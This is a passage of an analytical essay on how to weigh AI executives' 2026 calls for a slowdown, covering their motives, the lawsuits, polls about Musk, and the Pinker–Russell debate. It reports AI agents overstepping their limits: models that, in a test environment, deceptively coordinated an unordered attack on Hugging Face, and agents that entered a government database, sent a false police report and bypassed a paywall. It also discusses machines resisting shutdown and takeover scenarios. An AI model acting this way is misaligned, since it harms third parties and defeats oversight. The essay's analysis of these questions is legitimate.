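The essay went online at 10 a.m. Washington time. Berkowitz recounts that Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis followed at 7 p.m. But they committed to very little that anyone could check. Hassabis thought the details needed work. Huamani reported that Altman said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", though none of them specified how much slower.

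Berkowitz also wrote that Musk "had pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk was the most famous person to sign the 2023 letter, so this is true only if that letter doesn't count, perhaps because a nonprofit organised it and most of the signatories didn't work for AI companies. His positions over the years are easier to interpret alongside what he owned at the time.

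| Date | What Musk supported | His position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Some regulatory oversight | No company devoted to AI |
| March 2023 | A six-month pause | Setting up xAI, which had no model |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Running xAI, which the bill would probably have covered |
| September 2026 | A slower pace for all the leading companies | Running SpaceX, which had bought xAI |

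Musk did not sign the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which xAI was trying to build. Berkowitz's remark fits that period better than it fits Musk's whole career.

Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about research, since researchers can't learn much about how a model would deceive people if it can't carry out a plan. But the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted time to write rules and set up audits, which didn't require dangerous models. If governments and companies had done this work then, Amodei might not have had to ask for outside evaluators three years later.

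### The answers from Sacks, Trump and the other companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, replied the same night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry or its leading firms shape the rules to serve themselves.

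The next day, Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said he didn't want to give up America's edge over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that soon afterward he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail.

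Other technology companies were divided. In Huamani's account, Zuckerberg argued that each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and could do so without coordinating with the others. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. His colleague Mustafa Suleyman also wanted to develop AI safely, but complained that Anthropic made the problem worse by treating its model, Claude, too much like a person.

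Within three weeks, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord probably didn't require much of Amodei or Zuckerberg, since both could sign it equally easily.

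### What the companies did next

By November Anthropic was letting outsiders examine its work in some depth. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

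ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this result with Amodei's essay. The contrast is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it doesn't prove that Amodei broke a promise. The comparison covers roughly the year up to October 2026, most of which came before the essay. He had also said that Anthropic would commit alone only to the first step of his plan, and limits on the rate of progress were part of the second. The study does show how hard it would be to catch a company that failed to slow down, because outsiders who measure its speed can't observe how fast it would have gone otherwise.

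The study also shows a weakness in Amodei's first step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for a company that fears a race, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could give the same one. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence it had been unable to discuss, but the public has to take the redacted material on trust.

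OpenAI has moved more slowly on evaluators. In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thought the assessors were good choices but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge.

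OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions about going public. Altman said that OpenAI would not do so in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But Basu reported that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic went public, and in November Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described its share sale as a blockbuster.

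Google and SpaceX appear to have done little in public beyond signing the accord. Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body earlier in the year. Musk had suggested over the summer that rival companies get a week or two to test each other's new models before release, arguing that few officials would understand the models well enough.

### What a warning from an interested speaker is worth

When the head of an AI company calls for a slowdown, his financial interest makes the warning weaker evidence of danger, but not worthless. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that he would call for one with probability 0.5 if AI were likely to escape human control. If it were not, he might still do so with probability 0.25, because the call brings him publicity and could lead to rules that hurt his smaller rivals. His warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2, so a listener who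 began with a 10% estimate of the danger should move to about 18%.

Suppose a researcher at the same company can speak freely only if she gives up her job. She would resign in public with probability 0.08 if the danger were real and 0.01 if it were not. She is much less likely to warn than her employer in either case, but her warning has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it should raise the same listener's probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 47%.

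This seems to make Coxon's resignation far more important than Amodei's essay. But the calculation assumes that the listener had picked out the researcher in advance and was waiting to see what she did. In practice people hear about whoever happens to resign. Suppose that a company has 3,000 employees, and each would independently resign in protest with probability 0.001 even if there were no danger at all. The chance that at least one of them does so is

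1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

One resignation from such a company is therefore almost no evidence of danger, however much the person gave up by resigning. If a real danger raised each employee's probability of resigning to 0.008, the company could expect about 24 resignations instead of three, so the number of people who leave is much more informative than any single departure. Coxon's reasons may still be good. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported his complaint that the leading companies were neglecting to develop their models responsibly, and readers can investigate that complaint without giving the resignation any weight.

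The employees' petition had many signatures, but the signers risked little because a chief scientist had also signed and the company had helped with the wording.

The executives have also made some sacrifices, and these deserve more weight than their posts on X. Anthropic lost time when it paused some training, though it's unclear how much. OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money from the public, at least for now. A company that admits outside evaluators risks having them publish something damaging, as METR did. None of these sacrifices is large compared with valuations of more than a trillion dollars. They also show only that the executives take the danger seriously, not that they are right about it, since people sometimes make large sacrifices for false beliefs.

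### The marketing explanation

Many critics think the warnings are a form of advertising. They reason that a product that might destroy civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful, so investors may want a share of it. Anthropic's prospectus lends this theory some support. According to Basu, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

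The warning in the prospectus is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because companies list every danger they can think of in such documents. Investors who lose money can sue more easily over a risk that the company concealed than over one it disclosed. Anthropic would therefore have had reason to include the warning whether it was sincere, cynical or just careful.

Other evidence counts against the theory. Musk began warning before he had an AI product to sell. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that share prices around the world dipped on the first trading day after the September announcements, so investors as a group did not take the call as good news. A company also doesn't need to frighten anyone to sell AI. Zuckerberg and Huang have done well with the more ordinary approach of promising benefits and saying the risks are manageable.

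A subtler version of the charge is that talk of uncontrollable machines serves as an excuse. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made this argument when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused the company of "self-serving statements" that evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. He argued that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also alleged that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

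This argument has some merit, since it is more comfortable for a company to say that its AI went rogue than to admit that it let this happen. But Bonta's facts also support worries about losing control of AI. By his account, OpenAI's models can be deceptive and destructive in pursuit of a task, and hundreds of them coordinated an attack that nobody had ordered. Even if a company is to blame for allowing this behaviour, the behaviour can still be a reason to fear more capable models.

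### The capture explanation

The charge of regulatory capture is better supported than the charge of advertising, because a coordinated slowdown would help the companies already in front. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that it could lock in their lead. Amodei more or less agrees about the effect. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that feared losing ground, but a start-up could fairly read this as confirming that a slowdown would protect the leading companies.

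Some of the proposed institutions have the same drawback. Hassabis thought his standards body would probably need industry funding to attract good people and pay for large-scale tests. Under Musk's proposal, established companies could examine a newcomer's model early and find fault with it. He said this would give competitors an incentive "to keep the others honest", but they would also have an incentive to exaggerate any faults they found. Even METR is a controversial choice of referee. Olson noted that sceptics object to its financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and that many safety organisations employ former employees of the companies they assess.

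Many American businesses use cheap models that anyone can download and adapt, and Chinese start-ups make most of the best ones. China is unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, so Olson expected that an attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on Chinese models. Such restrictions might be justified on safety grounds, but they would also remove some of the strongest competition that Anthropic and OpenAI face.

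In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that placed its main burdens on the largest developers. This was a strange bill to fight if OpenAI wanted rules that only rich companies could afford. The record better fits a company that supports regulation in general but resists particular laws that would cost it money, which a business might do whether or not it was afraid of AI.

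The timing suggests another motive. Berkowitz pointed out that the call came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were eager to act and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. The companies may have hoped to get moderate rules they had helped write before Congress imposed harsher ones. That would be self-interested, but not quite in the way Sacks alleged, since the companies would be limiting their losses from regulation that was coming anyway.

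Sacks's dare is a reasonable test up to a point. If Amodei believes what he wrote, he must be willing to do some things without being forced, and he has done a few. But Sacks asked for more. A company might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, because it thinks a less careful rival would take the lead. A fisherman can likewise support a limit on everybody's catch without tying up his own boat while the others empty the sea. Failing this test would show that Anthropic was unwilling to sacrifice itself, as most sincere people would be.

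The critics have interests as well. Sacks and Gurley became known for investing in technology start-ups, which a slowdown led by the biggest laboratories could hurt. Huang sells more chips when companies build AI faster. Zuckerberg's company was trying to catch up with the four that called for a slowdown. Each of them might well have dismissed the danger even if it were real, so their dismissals deserve the same skepticism as the warnings.

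Gavin Baker, a technology investor, probably had the fairest view of Amodei's motives. He thought Amodei was surely sincere, and that the proposals would also be good for his business in the long run. People find it easy to believe things that would make them richer. But the proposals should be judged on their contents. A rule requiring independent inspections could both reduce a real danger and entrench Anthropic. Legislators could keep the safety benefit and lessen Anthropic's advantage by choosing inspectors whose income doesn't depend on the companies.

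### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. The suit rests on concerns voiced by the companies' own leaders, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) gives as examples Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Musk's 2023 statement to Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

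The nonprofits don't rely on the warnings alone. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, begins with the Hugging Face attack. It then alleges that, in other incidents, AI agents got into an Australian government health database without permission, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, and that they themselves have had to divert money from other work to deal with the harm.

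An executive's warning helps plaintiffs because it makes it hard for his company to claim that it didn't know of the danger. It is weaker evidence that the danger exists. Amodei's one-in-four estimate is his own judgement, and a court would still have to ask what he based it on. The nonprofits and Bonta are both suing OpenAI under California's unfair competition law, but the nonprofits treat the industry's talk of losing control of AI as an admission, while Bonta treats OpenAI's talk of it as an evasion.

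If the suit succeeds, or even if it is merely expensive, executives will have a new reason to keep quiet, because lawyers may quote them. A warning that an executive gives anyway will be stronger evidence that he means it. The public would also hear fewer warnings, and the industry's silence would be less reassuring. But keeping quiet may not protect a company, since the nonprofits sued Meta with the rest even though Zuckerberg rejected the slowdown.

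## How a speaker's conduct reflects on the warning

The nonprofits that sued the AI companies in November 2026 quoted Musk on the danger of AI, although about half of Americans have an unfavourable opinion of him. A court can call experts to examine what he said, but most people who hear his warning have no way to check whether a superintelligent machine would resist correction, so they are likely to judge the warning by their opinion of him.

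People's opinions of Elon Musk mostly have little to do with AI. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a soldier highly for physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence and character, more consistently than any real link between those qualities could explain. Psychologists call this the halo effect. For years it helped Musk, who became famous for cars and rockets and then found an audience on other subjects. In early 2020 Sam Harris, then still a friend, told him that "much of the world looks to you as an authority on all things technical", according to the British magazine Prospect.

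The halo effect can also work against a speaker. YouGov asked 1,133 American citizens which words described Musk (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026). Among Democrats, 7% chose "brilliant", compared with 52% of Republicans, and 10% chose "an inventor", compared with 49%. Only 26% of Democrats chose "an entrepreneur", compared with 67% of Republicans, although he clearly is one. Some Democrats probably just didn't want to choose anything that sounded like praise, but people who won't call Musk an entrepreneur are unlikely to credit him with insight into superintelligence.

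### The argument and the witness

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is a fallacy. If most goals give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, that remains true when Musk repeats it, and pointing to his posts on X does not address the claim.

But much of what Musk tells people about AI is closer to testimony, because he gives a date or a probability and they have to take his word for it. In a 2026 podcast interview, for example, he predicted that space would be the most economical place to run AI within 36 months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz answered "No" and cited a prediction market that gave the idea a 19% chance. He added that he couldn't trust Musk's judgement, or trust that Musk was saying what he really believed. Those are reasonable grounds for discounting a witness. Mowshowitz is himself very worried about AI, so he evidently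 doesn't think Musk's unreliability makes the danger any smaller.

People can also discount a warning too much. Anyone who concludes that AI is safe because Musk calls it dangerous is assuming that he is more likely to raise the alarm when AI is safe than when it is dangerous.

A speaker who has been badly wrong about another danger, or has refused to admit a mistake, gives listeners more reason for doubt than one who insults people online, since a rude person may still be a good judge of technology. Harris has accused Musk of badly misjudging another danger and of refusing to admit a mistake.

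### Harris's break with Musk

In January 2025 Harris published a post called "The Trouble With Elon Musk", describing how his friendship with Musk ended. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that the two men argued about Covid early in the pandemic. Musk bet $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would not see 35,000 cases. Harris says that he tried to raise the threshold to 3.5 million, and that Musk accused him of losing his mind.

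These stakes make sense only for someone who is almost certain of winning. If *p* is the probability that Musk loses, the bet is worth taking when

*p* × $1,000,000 < (1 − *p*) × $1,000,

which means that *p* must be below about 0.1%. A bet between friends is not a careful forecast, but Musk was clearly very confident. A few weeks later the country had about 600,000 cases and 35,000 deaths. Harris texted Musk to ask whether that was more than 35,000 cases, and says that he never got an answer. This is Harris's side of the story, and Musk's representatives did not immediately respond when Fortune asked for his.

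If the account is accurate, it is a good reason to distrust Musk's confidence about other dangers. It doesn't suggest that he fears AI because he is an alarmist, though, since his mistake was to dismiss a real danger, the pandemic.

Musk's explanation of the fear of Covid may be more useful to sceptics of AI risk. Slobodian and Tarnoff, in *When (and Why) Exactly Did Elon Musk Make His Hard Turn*, trace his political shift to March 2020, when he tweeted that "the coronavirus panic is dumb", his first tweet to get more than a million likes. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "you can't talk people out of a good panic", and by the end of the month he was using the phrase "mind virus". A sceptic could describe the fear of AI in the same terms, and Musk did a lot to spread that fear. But an idea can spread quickly and also be true, as the warnings about Covid were.

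Musk has since publicly called Harris "mentally ill" and "an utter idiot", and Harris wrote that there was something seriously wrong with Musk's "moral compass". Harris was still warning about AI on his podcast in 2026. He had his own reasons for thinking it dangerous, so he could lose all respect for Musk without revising them. Someone who believed in the danger only because Musk did would have had to reconsider it after losing respect for him.

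### How far Musk's standing fell

Musk championed action on climate change and often supported Democratic candidates before he moved to the right. In early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's project to shrink the federal government. Thousands of federal employees lost their jobs or quit under pressure. Musk talked of cutting $1 trillion in spending but later lowered the target to $150 billion, and DOGE regularly overstated its progress, according to *As Elon Musk gained power in Washington, his popularity has fallen*, an Associated Press report in The Star. The share of Americans with a favourable view of him fell from 41% in December 2024 to 33% in April 2025.

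Gallup asked about 14 people in the news that July, and Musk came last. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Is The Most Disliked Figure In America* reported that his net rating, favourable minus unfavourable, had fallen from −4 percentage points in January to −28. Pope Leo came first with a net rating of +46. Catholic World Report's *New Gallup poll finds Pope Leo XIV ranks most favorable* (2025) put his unfavourable rating at 11%. Ten months later Leo warned about AI in his first encyclical, so the most and least popular people in that poll have both called AI a danger.

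Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) is more recent. The polls compare as follows, with "net" meaning favourable minus unfavourable.

| Poll | People asked | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, April 2025 | 1,260 | 33% favourable | about 10% favourable | about 70% favourable |
| Gallup, July 2025 | 1,002 | net −28 | net −86 | net +38 |
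| YouGov, January 2026 | 1,133 | 34% favourable, 54% unfavourable | 8% favourable, 87% unfavourable | 67% favourable, 21% unfavourable |
| Verasight, April 2026 | 2,000 | 34% favourable, 47% unfavourable | – | – |

Musk may look less unpopular in the Verasight poll partly because people could answer "neither favorable nor unfavorable", and 16% did. The favourable share, which is easier to compare, was almost the same in April 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. This suggests most of the damage to his popularity came from his politics and government work. The two scandals over xAI's chatbot, Grok, came after April 2025 and seem to have made little further difference, although they are better evidence of how he handles AI.

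Musk has since tried to distance himself from Trump's movement. *CNN Data Guru Highlights MAGA's Shocking -41 Net Approval Rating* (Bahney, 2026) reports that he said "I'm not MAGA" in November 2026, after spending nearly $500 million on Trump-backed candidates in the midterm elections. CNN's polling analyst, Harry Enten, thought Musk was a businessman leaving a failing brand. The spending also bears on Musk's warnings, because in September he had endorsed a slower pace for AI, and Trump had called efforts to limit the technology part of a conspiracy. Musk may have spent much of the money before then, but slowing AI evidently wasn't what he cared about most when he chose candidates.

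### Grok and xAI's safety record

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to X users. xAI apologised a few days later and blamed a change that had brought back some old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

Around the start of 2026, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. In mid-January X announced new restrictions on such editing.

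YouGov's poll happened to run during this scandal and found that 80% of people thought AI tools should not be allowed to make "undressed" images of real adults, and 90% said the same about images of children. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers. Yet two-thirds of the Republicans had a favourable view of Musk, so they either hadn't heard about Grok's images, didn't hold him responsible, or cared more about other things.

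xAI was also slow to publish its safety plans. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it promised, along with other AI companies, to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit in February 2025. It produced a draft by then that applied only to future models, and did not finish the framework until August. In July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its leading competitors usually publish, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund, gave xAI a D for safety that month. The best grade went to Anthropic, which got a C+.

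This record is strong evidence against Musk's claim that he builds AI more carefully than his rivals, a claim he needed to justify joining the race. It also gives some reason to doubt that he is as frightened as he says, although a founder trying to catch up might cut corners even if he feared the result.

xAI's handling of Grok does not show that AI is safe. The "MechaHitler" posts slightly support the view that it is dangerous, since xAI failed to foresee what a few lines of instructions would do. But xAI's staff could change the instructions again, and Grok did not resist, so the incident is weak evidence that people will lose control of AI. The images Grok produced are even weaker evidence of that, because it was doing what its users asked.

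### Whether the damage reached the cause

Musk's reputation did affect his car company. In June 2025, only about a third of Americans had a favourable view of Tesla, compared with about 60% for Ford and General Motors and 72% for Toyota, according to AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025). Republicans liked Tesla more than Democrats did. This gap was much smaller for Ford and General Motors and absent for Toyota, so the parties' views of carmakers in general can't explain it. Jalopnik thought Musk had also reduced interest in other companies' electric cars. If so, he might have made the warning about AI less believable even when other people gave it.

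Comparing the parties gives a rough test. Democrats turned against Musk far more than Republicans did. If his conduct had discredited the warning, one would expect Democrats to have become less worried about AI, or at least to have grown worried more slowly. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2021, before Musk's political turn, 31% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said that they were. By 2025 the figures were 51% and 50%. The rise among Democrats was therefore larger by

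(51 − 31) − (50 − 45) = 15 percentage points,

which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Concern also rose in the country as a whole. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) cites Pew's finding that more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Most of that increase had happened by 2023, before Musk's ratings collapsed, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. YouGov's polls match the timing of his fall better. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from about a third in December 2024 to 49% in January 2026.

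In the January poll, Republicans were 59 points more likely than Democrats to view Musk favourably. But 48% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expected AI's effects to be negative, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so Democrats' dislike of Musk hadn't made them relaxed about AI.

Dislike of Musk may even have made Democrats more worried about AI. Musk both sells AI and warns about it, so someone who dislikes him could trust his warning less but fear his product more, and a poll would show only the combined effect. Democrats may also have become more concerned because Trump embraced the AI industry, or because they had started using chatbots at work. The poll questions were all about AI in general, so the answers don't rule out that Musk made people less willing to believe in the risk of extinction specifically. On the related question of human control, though, Harris voters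 were more supportive than Trump voters in the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll.

YouGov could run a better test with the data it already has. It asked the same people about Musk and about AI, so it could compare worry about AI among Democrats who strongly dislike him and Democrats who don't. Asking them whether they know he has warned about AI would also help. If only those who knew became less worried as they turned against him, that would be fairly good evidence that he had damaged the cause.

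Young Americans' distrust extends well beyond Musk. In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab published a poll of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. It asked which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 70% did not trust Musk, 69% did not trust Altman and 71% did not trust Zuckerberg. According to TechSpot, 24% trusted Amodei, compared with 30% for Musk. Amodei has had no scandal like Musk's, but he is less famous. Nearly everyone gave one answer or the other, so many people who had never heard of him probably chose "don't trust".

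The distrust seems to be directed at the industry as a whole. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which just 14% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on society. Even an executive who behaves well may therefore struggle to persuade young people. But that need not hurt the case for regulation, since people who distrust the companies have a reason to want someone else to supervise them. In the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to set rules for AI, 36% wanted an independent expert body to do it, and only 8% wanted no regulation.

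### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid many of the people who worked on AI risk, though he was never well known for warning about it himself. He supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. His foundation, the Future Fund, promised more than $100 million in grants in 2022, some of it for AI safety, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed that November. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

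The most direct damage was financial. The foundation's staff resigned, and researchers who were counting on its grants had to find money elsewhere. Damage to the public case is harder to find. The Center for AI Safety had received millions of dollars from FTX, yet Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed its statement on extinction in May 2023, only six months after FTX's collapse. Many of the statement's readers had probably never connected Bankman-Fried with AI.

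Since Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud was exposed, opponents of AI regulation have often brought up his name. The fraud has no bearing on whether a machine would resist correction, but critics have a better point about how he reasoned. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said he would repeatedly accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, but the chance that the world survives ten of them is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

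Some arguments for putting AI risk ahead of every other problem hold that a tiny chance of losing an enormous future outweighs almost anything else, which is similar to the reasoning behind Bankman-Fried's bet. People alarmed by that bet have good reason to be wary of those arguments, but they can worry about AI without relying on them. Someone who accepts Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe can want to prevent it simply because they and their children might die.

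His case also gives people a reason to ask who pays for AI safety work. For years a few wealthy donors provided much of the money, and researchers who disagreed with those donors may have found it harder to get grants. Some of the agreement among safety organisations about the danger may therefore reflect whom the donors chose to fund.

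## Renowned intellectuals who dismissed the danger

Musk's conduct and Bankman-Fried's fraud gave people reasons to distrust some of those who warned about AI or funded that work. Several famous intellectuals objected to the warning itself. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has done so in the most detail. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* mocked the fear as the "Robopocalypse". Bill Gates called the book his new favourite of all time, three years after saying that superintelligence worried him.

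### Intelligence and the desire for power

Pinker thinks that people who fear a takeover confuse being smart with wanting something. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which comes from the book, he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and argued that the goal has to come from elsewhere. People like to dominate rivals because natural selection is a competition. A designed machine could instead resemble the shmoos of an old comic strip, clever creatures that happily barbecue themselves for humans to eat. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a version of the argument that accuses the pessimists of projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

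Bostrom agrees with Pinker that a clever machine could have almost any goal. Pinker disputes Bostrom's next step, that most goals give a machine a reason to survive and gather resources. In a June 2020 podcast with Stuart Russell, which the Future of Life Institute transcribed as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker called the argument about survival fallacious. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee gives up its life when it stings.

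The phone is a poor example because it can't plan. The bee can't plan much either, but it fits the argument Pinker was attacking, because it is built to serve its colony and dies when that helps the colony. Bostrom claims only that a system has a reason to preserve itself while it is still needed to achieve its goal, and most goals take time to achieve. Russell said he knew of no serious thinker in the field who believed the problem was a will to dominate.

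Yann LeCun makes much the same objection as Pinker, and his Turing Award gives it more weight. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American. In an online exchange that followed, Russell brought up the robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun answered that the robot loses its reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very stupid engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. This grants most of Russell's point, because the robot still has a reason to resist being switched off until the coffee arrives. Safety then depends on whether engineers can write the safeguards.

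### The common sense of engineers

Steven Pinker thinks the pessimists' favourite stories are self-refuting. In one, an AI that controls the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody told it not to. In another, an AI turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Pinker objected that the designers would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. He noted that even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. He also quoted Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because staying up is part of what building a bridge means.

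Russell doesn't think AI researchers know how to build safe AI yet. He told Pinker that giving a machine many goals doesn't help, because together they still amount to one ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave things out. People never list the colour of the sky among the things they value, since nobody is proposing to change it, but they would be upset if a machine made it orange with pink stripes. Testing can also miss problems. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an error in its arithmetic, and a test of a machine that acts in the world would also have to cover how the world responds.

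Pinker's better point was that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a brilliant machine shouldn't make the paper-clip mistake. Today's chatbots do usually understand what people are asking for. But in a review of *Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noticed that this conflicts with Pinker's first point, that intelligence and goals are separate. If they are, Aaronson asked, why couldn't great intelligence serve a goal that looks insane to us? A machine could know exactly what its makers meant and pursue something else, much as a con man understands what his victim wants.

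Evidence could also test Pinker's trust in engineers, and in 2020 he half admitted that he might have "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". Testing a system before releasing it is good advice, but the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

### Whether superintelligence means anything

Pinker also doubts that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. He describes intelligence as a set of gadgets, each suited to particular problems, so he thinks it makes no sense to imagine a machine with much more of it than we have. In the 2018 book he wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence. He was mistaken, because DeepMind and OpenAI had both announced that aim years before.

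Pinker and Aaronson returned to the question in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define general intelligence but thought he could give an example, a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. If it started with the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours, and in a year it would do a thousand years of thinking. With sped-up copies of other geniuses as well, ordinary people would soon have little to contribute to science.

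Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein believed that only a world government could save humanity, and Pinker argued that a machine that reached the same opinion in seconds would not obviously be superintelligent. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows so fast with their complexity that searching them a thousand times faster would barely help. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein already had the real one's talent for knowing where to look.

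Aaronson had the stronger argument in this exchange. We can see that the sped-up scientists would outthink us without defining intelligence, and their views on world government don't change that. But Pinker was right that experiments would still take time, which is also a problem for Harris's claim about 20,000 years of work in a week.

In Enlightenment Now, Steven Pinker borrowed a point from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. An AI that designed a better chip for itself would still need somebody to build a factory, supply it with energy and import the materials. Scott Aaronson replied in his review that a mammoth could have said something similar about early humans, who were clever but small and slow. By Aaronson's own estimate, the human takeover lasted between ten thousand and a million years, so the mammoth would have been right for a long time. The comparison shows that intelligence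 can eventually prevail, but Naam's point is still a good argument against predictions of an overnight takeover.

### Chomsky on understanding

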